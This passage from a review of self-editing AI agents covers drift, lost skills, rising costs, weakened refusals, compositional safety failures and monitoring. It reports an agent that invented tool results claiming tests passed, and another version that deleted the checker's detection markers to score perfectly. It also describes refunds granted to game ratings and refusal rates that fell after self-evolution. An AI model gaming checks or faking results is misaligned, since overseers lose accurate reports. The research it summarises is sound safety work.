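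Operators could treat temporary and lasting changes differently. An agent could freely make tools for its current task inside a sandbox that limits what they can access, but anything that later tasks would load would need to pass tests and get approval first. This would keep much of the benefit of adapting during a task and leave far fewer changes to review.

An agent may still make more changes than people can read. If each change takes half an hour to check, one reviewer can check 16 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that proposes 100 lasting changes a day would need more than six reviewers. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change much faster than people can audit or understand them. They also expect sandboxes and controlled tests to become harder to maintain as the systems grow more capable. They offer no complete solution, and describe the problem as deciding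 how much to trust such systems to act without constant checking, given their possible benefits to science and well-being.

If people cannot read every change, they have to rely on automatic tests for most of them, even though such tests make errors. With a list like Fu and colleagues', people can review only the changes that look most dangerous. But the rule that broke a category of GAIA2 tasks altered no permissions, credentials or review requirements, so it would not have needed anyone's approval under that list. The automatic tests could have caught it only if they included a task from that category.

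## How a self-editing agent can drift from what was approved

After thirty edits, an agent may be a very different program from the one people approved, even if each edit looked reasonable. Drift is accumulated change away from the approved behaviour or limits, so measuring it requires a fixed reference. The reference might be a set of tasks the agent could do when it was approved, a list of requests it had to refuse, or a budget for each task. An agent that still does those tasks, refuses those requests and stays within budget has not drifted, even if its code has changed a great deal.

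A self-editing agent can drift in five ways: it can lose skills, lose the ability to repair itself, pursue a metric instead of the goal it is meant to measure, weaken its safety limits, or use more resources. Each needs its own check because a benchmark score can rise while any of them is happening.

### Lost skills and failed repairs

Xu's agent failed a whole category of GAIA2 tasks because of a rule it had added as a sensible response to a mistake. In a practice task, the agent had sent the user a question, received no reply, and placed an order that it could not undo. According to the messaging tool's description, a successful call ended the agent's turn, so the agent added a rule that ended the task after such a call. But in GAIA2's "adaptability" tasks, the situation changes after the agent's first message, and the agent has to keep working. It had solved 8 of 20 such tasks before the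 edit and solved none afterwards.

Edits that help an agent solve some tasks often make it fail others. Rong He reanalysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit fixed about 7 that the agent had failed and broke about 6 that it had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, because each version attempted each task only once.

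*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) studies scaffolds that evolve on one coding benchmark and then on another. In almost every benchmark order, performance on the earlier benchmark fell substantially, though by widely varying amounts.

An agent can relearn a lost skill only if its improver still works, and some of Gödel Agent's edits disabled its improver. *SEAGym* (2026) replays saved versions of an agent on the same 80 tasks. After one update wrongly changed the code that assembles messages for the model, the agent solved only 6 tasks, with 66 run errors. That search later recovered and finished with a net gain, but an agent whose improver depended on the same broken code might not have recovered.

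### A perfect score without a solution

The model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, the invented result showed six tests passing, but the model had not run any. That result then became part of the conversation, so the model continued as if the tests had passed.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-round search to see whether the system could fix this. The scaffold added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking program, which the agents could not see while editing, searched the model's own text for those markers, because finding them there would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Scores ranged from 0 to 2, and a version scored above 1 only if it used real tools and avoided imitation.

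One version scored 1.67 with partial but genuine fixes, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had removed the markers that the checker needed to detect the problem, despite an instruction not to change them.

The researchers caught the trick quickly because the search records every code change, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain account by one of the organisations behind the system. Ranking by score alone would have put the false solution above the partial one. Hiding the checking program from the agents made such tricks less common but did not prevent them.

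### Costs that nobody was watching

Xu ran the same five rounds of self-editing three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs used similar amounts of input, but two cost $650 and $624 while the third cost $203.

The difference came from caching, which lets a provider charge much less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. The starting scaffold only added text to the end of the conversation, so more than 90% of its input qualified for the lower price. In the two expensive runs, the agent began deleting old reasoning and shortening old tool results before every call. This shortened each request but changed its early part, so only 25% to 33% of the input qualified. At the listed prices, a million input tokens costs about $0.86 when 90% are cached and about $3.62 when 30% are.

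The editing instructions did not mention cost. The code can also grow unchecked. In an early run with no limit on new lines, the scaffold grew from 49 lines to 1,210 in five rounds.

### Weaker safety limits

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied harm that arises from an agent's own learning, even without an attacker. One test used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. Running on a Qwen3 coding model, it spent three rounds fixing ordinary bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

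Another test simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent's behaviour every ten rounds. The behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it had started to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A review at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. However, each check used only ten queries, so it could have missed smaller changes.

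The researchers also told the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. SE-Agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below its initial rate.

Work from 2026 adds larger samples and longer runs. In *SEABench* (2026), evolved agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for unevolved agents. Evolving added some failures and removed others, with 514 occurring only in the evolved agent and 242 only in the unevolved one. The benchmark uses stress tests, so these rates do not predict how often agents fail in ordinary use.

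*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests the safety of agents every 20 steps as they learn from experience in a simulated household. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first and then levelled off. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

Testing each edit separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose rules let an authorised group use any bank account in the agent's memory. One update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and one update to the memory adds an account called BoA. Neither update alone lets Bob use the account, but together they do, although nobody had decided to allow it.

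To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers used existing self-improvement methods to generate updates to the memory, prompts, skills and tools of an agent running on Qwen3-32B. None of the updates came from an attacker. They paired updates to different parts of the scaffold and ran four versions of the agent for each pair: the original, two with one update each, and one with both.

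A pair of updates was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update, applied alone, kept it safe and able to do its task. The pair counted as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates applied and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible. The table shows how many failures occurred with no safeguard and with each of three kinds of safeguard.

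| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | No safeguard | Retesting the whole scaffold | The researchers' monitor | Checking every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Some failures appeared only when three updates were combined. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible sets of three updates were unsafe, even though each update and each pair within the set was safe. On Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 eligible sets failed this way.

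These rates do not show how common the problem is in deployed agents, and the researchers did not intend them to. The AgentDojo pairs combine 60 versions of one refund calculation with only 11 updates, so the 22 failures are far from independent. Agent Security Bench covers a wider range, with 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent. Its tool update gave the agent a powerful new ability the task did not require, such as shutting down a system. Models also behave differently from run to run, so an update that was slightly unsafe by itself could have passed its own test by luck.

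Retesting the whole scaffold after each update checks the new update together with the earlier ones. But it finds a dangerous combination only if one of the test tasks uses all the parts involved. Otherwise the combination has no effect until a user's request brings those parts together.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If an agent stores ten items each in memory, prompts and tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three that combine items from different parts. Adding one item creates another 120 combinations.

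The researchers' monitor therefore keeps a map of combinations of parts that have acted together or plausibly could. After an update, it looks for new combinations close to the changed part, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor waits until all the parts of a listed combination are involved in the same decision, then checks the resulting action before it takes effect.

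The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures. It checked only 20% to 34% of the agent's actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. The agent completed about as many tasks either way. However, the monitor cannot catch a combination that is missing from its map.

### When safety is an objective of the search

A search that rewards only completed tasks does nothing to preserve other properties, such as security. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a search with two objectives instead. The agents in its experiments write software, and the search uses ordinary tests to measure whether the code works and real attacks to measure whether it is secure.

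The search keeps several scaffolds, each for a different balance between the objectives. It judges a scaffold by its largest weighted shortfall:

largest shortfall = max over objectives of weight × (best score so far − this scaffold's score)

Suppose both weights are one half, the best scores so far are 80% for working code and 90% for security, and a scaffold scores 70% and 60%. Its weighted shortfalls are 5 and 15 points, and the search uses only the larger one to score it. Only a higher security score would improve this result. With a simple average, a gain in one objective could offset a loss in the other.

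The researchers compared this with Meta-Harness, an outside optimizer that rewrites the whole scaffold, and with the Darwin Gödel Machine. All three searches ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table shows the change in security, in percentage points, on the tasks used in the search and on unfamiliar kinds of task.

| Search and objective | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, unfamiliar tasks | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, unfamiliar tasks |
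|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both in one score | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, both kept separate | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

When the search optimized only for working code, security on unfamiliar tasks fell, but by no more than about two tasks out of 28 or 30. The clearer result is that most of the security gained in a search disappeared on unfamiliar tasks, even when security was an objective, although Harmony Harness kept about half of the gain.

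When the search accepted only scaffolds above a set level of security, the share of secure code on the search tasks rose from 56.7% to just 60.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that this rule doesn't reward further gains in security once a scaffold meets the minimum. A weighted average of the two objectives reached 73.3%, and Harmony Harness reached 93.3%.

Harmony Harness's selection rule accounts for only part of its performance. The system also separates general tools from benchmark-specific ones and chooses which tools to use for each task. With these two features, 76.7% of its code was both working and secure, compared with 63.3% without them. When a weighted average replaced the selection rule and both features were kept, the figure was 70.0%.

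These experiments measure the security of the code that the agent writes for other people, so they do not show whether the agent would respect its own permissions. A search could still weaken any limit that its objectives leave out.

### Whether self-editing drifts more than outside design

An agent that edits itself may drift more than one with an outside designer, because its edits accumulate. If one edit introduces an error, the agent uses the faulty code or notes to write the next. The program that judges what needs changing also changes, so there is no fixed check to correct the drift.

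There is direct evidence that edits accumulate, but it also applies to agents designed in advance. Shao and colleagues also tested AFlow, a fixed search procedure that designs a workflow before it is used. After 20 rounds of search on ordinary coding problems, the chosen workflow refused only 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%. It generated three answers and tended to select the most detailed, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. The workflow looked harmless, so a person reading it before release might well have approved it. An offline search can accumulate as many edits in a week as an agent in use makes in months, but the search stops, and people can then test the result.

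Xu's run with GPT-5.6 Luna is the clearest case of an error that grew through later edits. In the first round, the agent added code to delete old parts of long conversations. Tasks then took longer because the deletions removed information the agent needed. The agent interpreted the longer runs as pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. On 89 of 100 GAIA2 tasks, it read the user's request and later deleted it. Its average score ended 9.23 points below the starting scaffold's.

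The agent misread the effects of its own edit, but this does not show that self-editing caused the misreading. An outside designer running on the same weak model could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same logs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a better comparison because its developers also ran it with a fixed improver. Rong He found that edits raised the SWE-bench score by an average of 1.1 points when agents edited themselves and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points when the original agent did all the editing. The effects of individual edits varied by about 7 points, so this difference could be chance. The self-editing agents also broke their code less often. In that experiment, inheriting earlier edits did not visibly make the improver worse. But these figures measure coding ability, and the developers did not track safety limits in the same way.

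Some self-editing agents have a way to correct drift, and others do not. Xu's system never compared a new version's score with the old one's, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests every version on the same tasks and can return to earlier versions in its archive. When run without the archive, it made little progress on SWE-bench.

However, an archive of earlier versions protects only the behavior that its records measure. If nobody tests refusals, operators cannot tell which earlier version still refused the right requests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. The survey treats this as a design constraint rather than a law of nature. In practice, this means some check has to come from outside the agent, which either approach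 allows.

A frozen agent can also fall below its approved performance if the tools, skills and helper agents that others supply to it change. When *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) changed these parts, the worst losses on work the agent could already do ranged from 4.0% to 34.7%, depending on what changed. Agents that adapted themselves sometimes did much better, but they did not reliably keep their old abilities or learn to use the new parts.

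None of these studies directly compares drift under the two arrangements. Shao and colleagues tested both SE-Agent and AFlow, but with different models and starting refusal rates. In *Harmony Harness*, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept less of its security gain than Meta-Harness on one benchmark and more on the other. Those two searches also differ in many ways besides what makes the edits.

DGM-Hyperagents and its fixed-improver baseline differ in a single line of code, so researchers could compare them directly by starting both from the same agent, giving them the same tasks, and running the same safety tests on every version. The survey also recommends using only harmless candidate edits and recording which ones the system rejects. Researchers could then tell whether an agent became less safe because the improver proposed worse edits or because the system chose badly among them.
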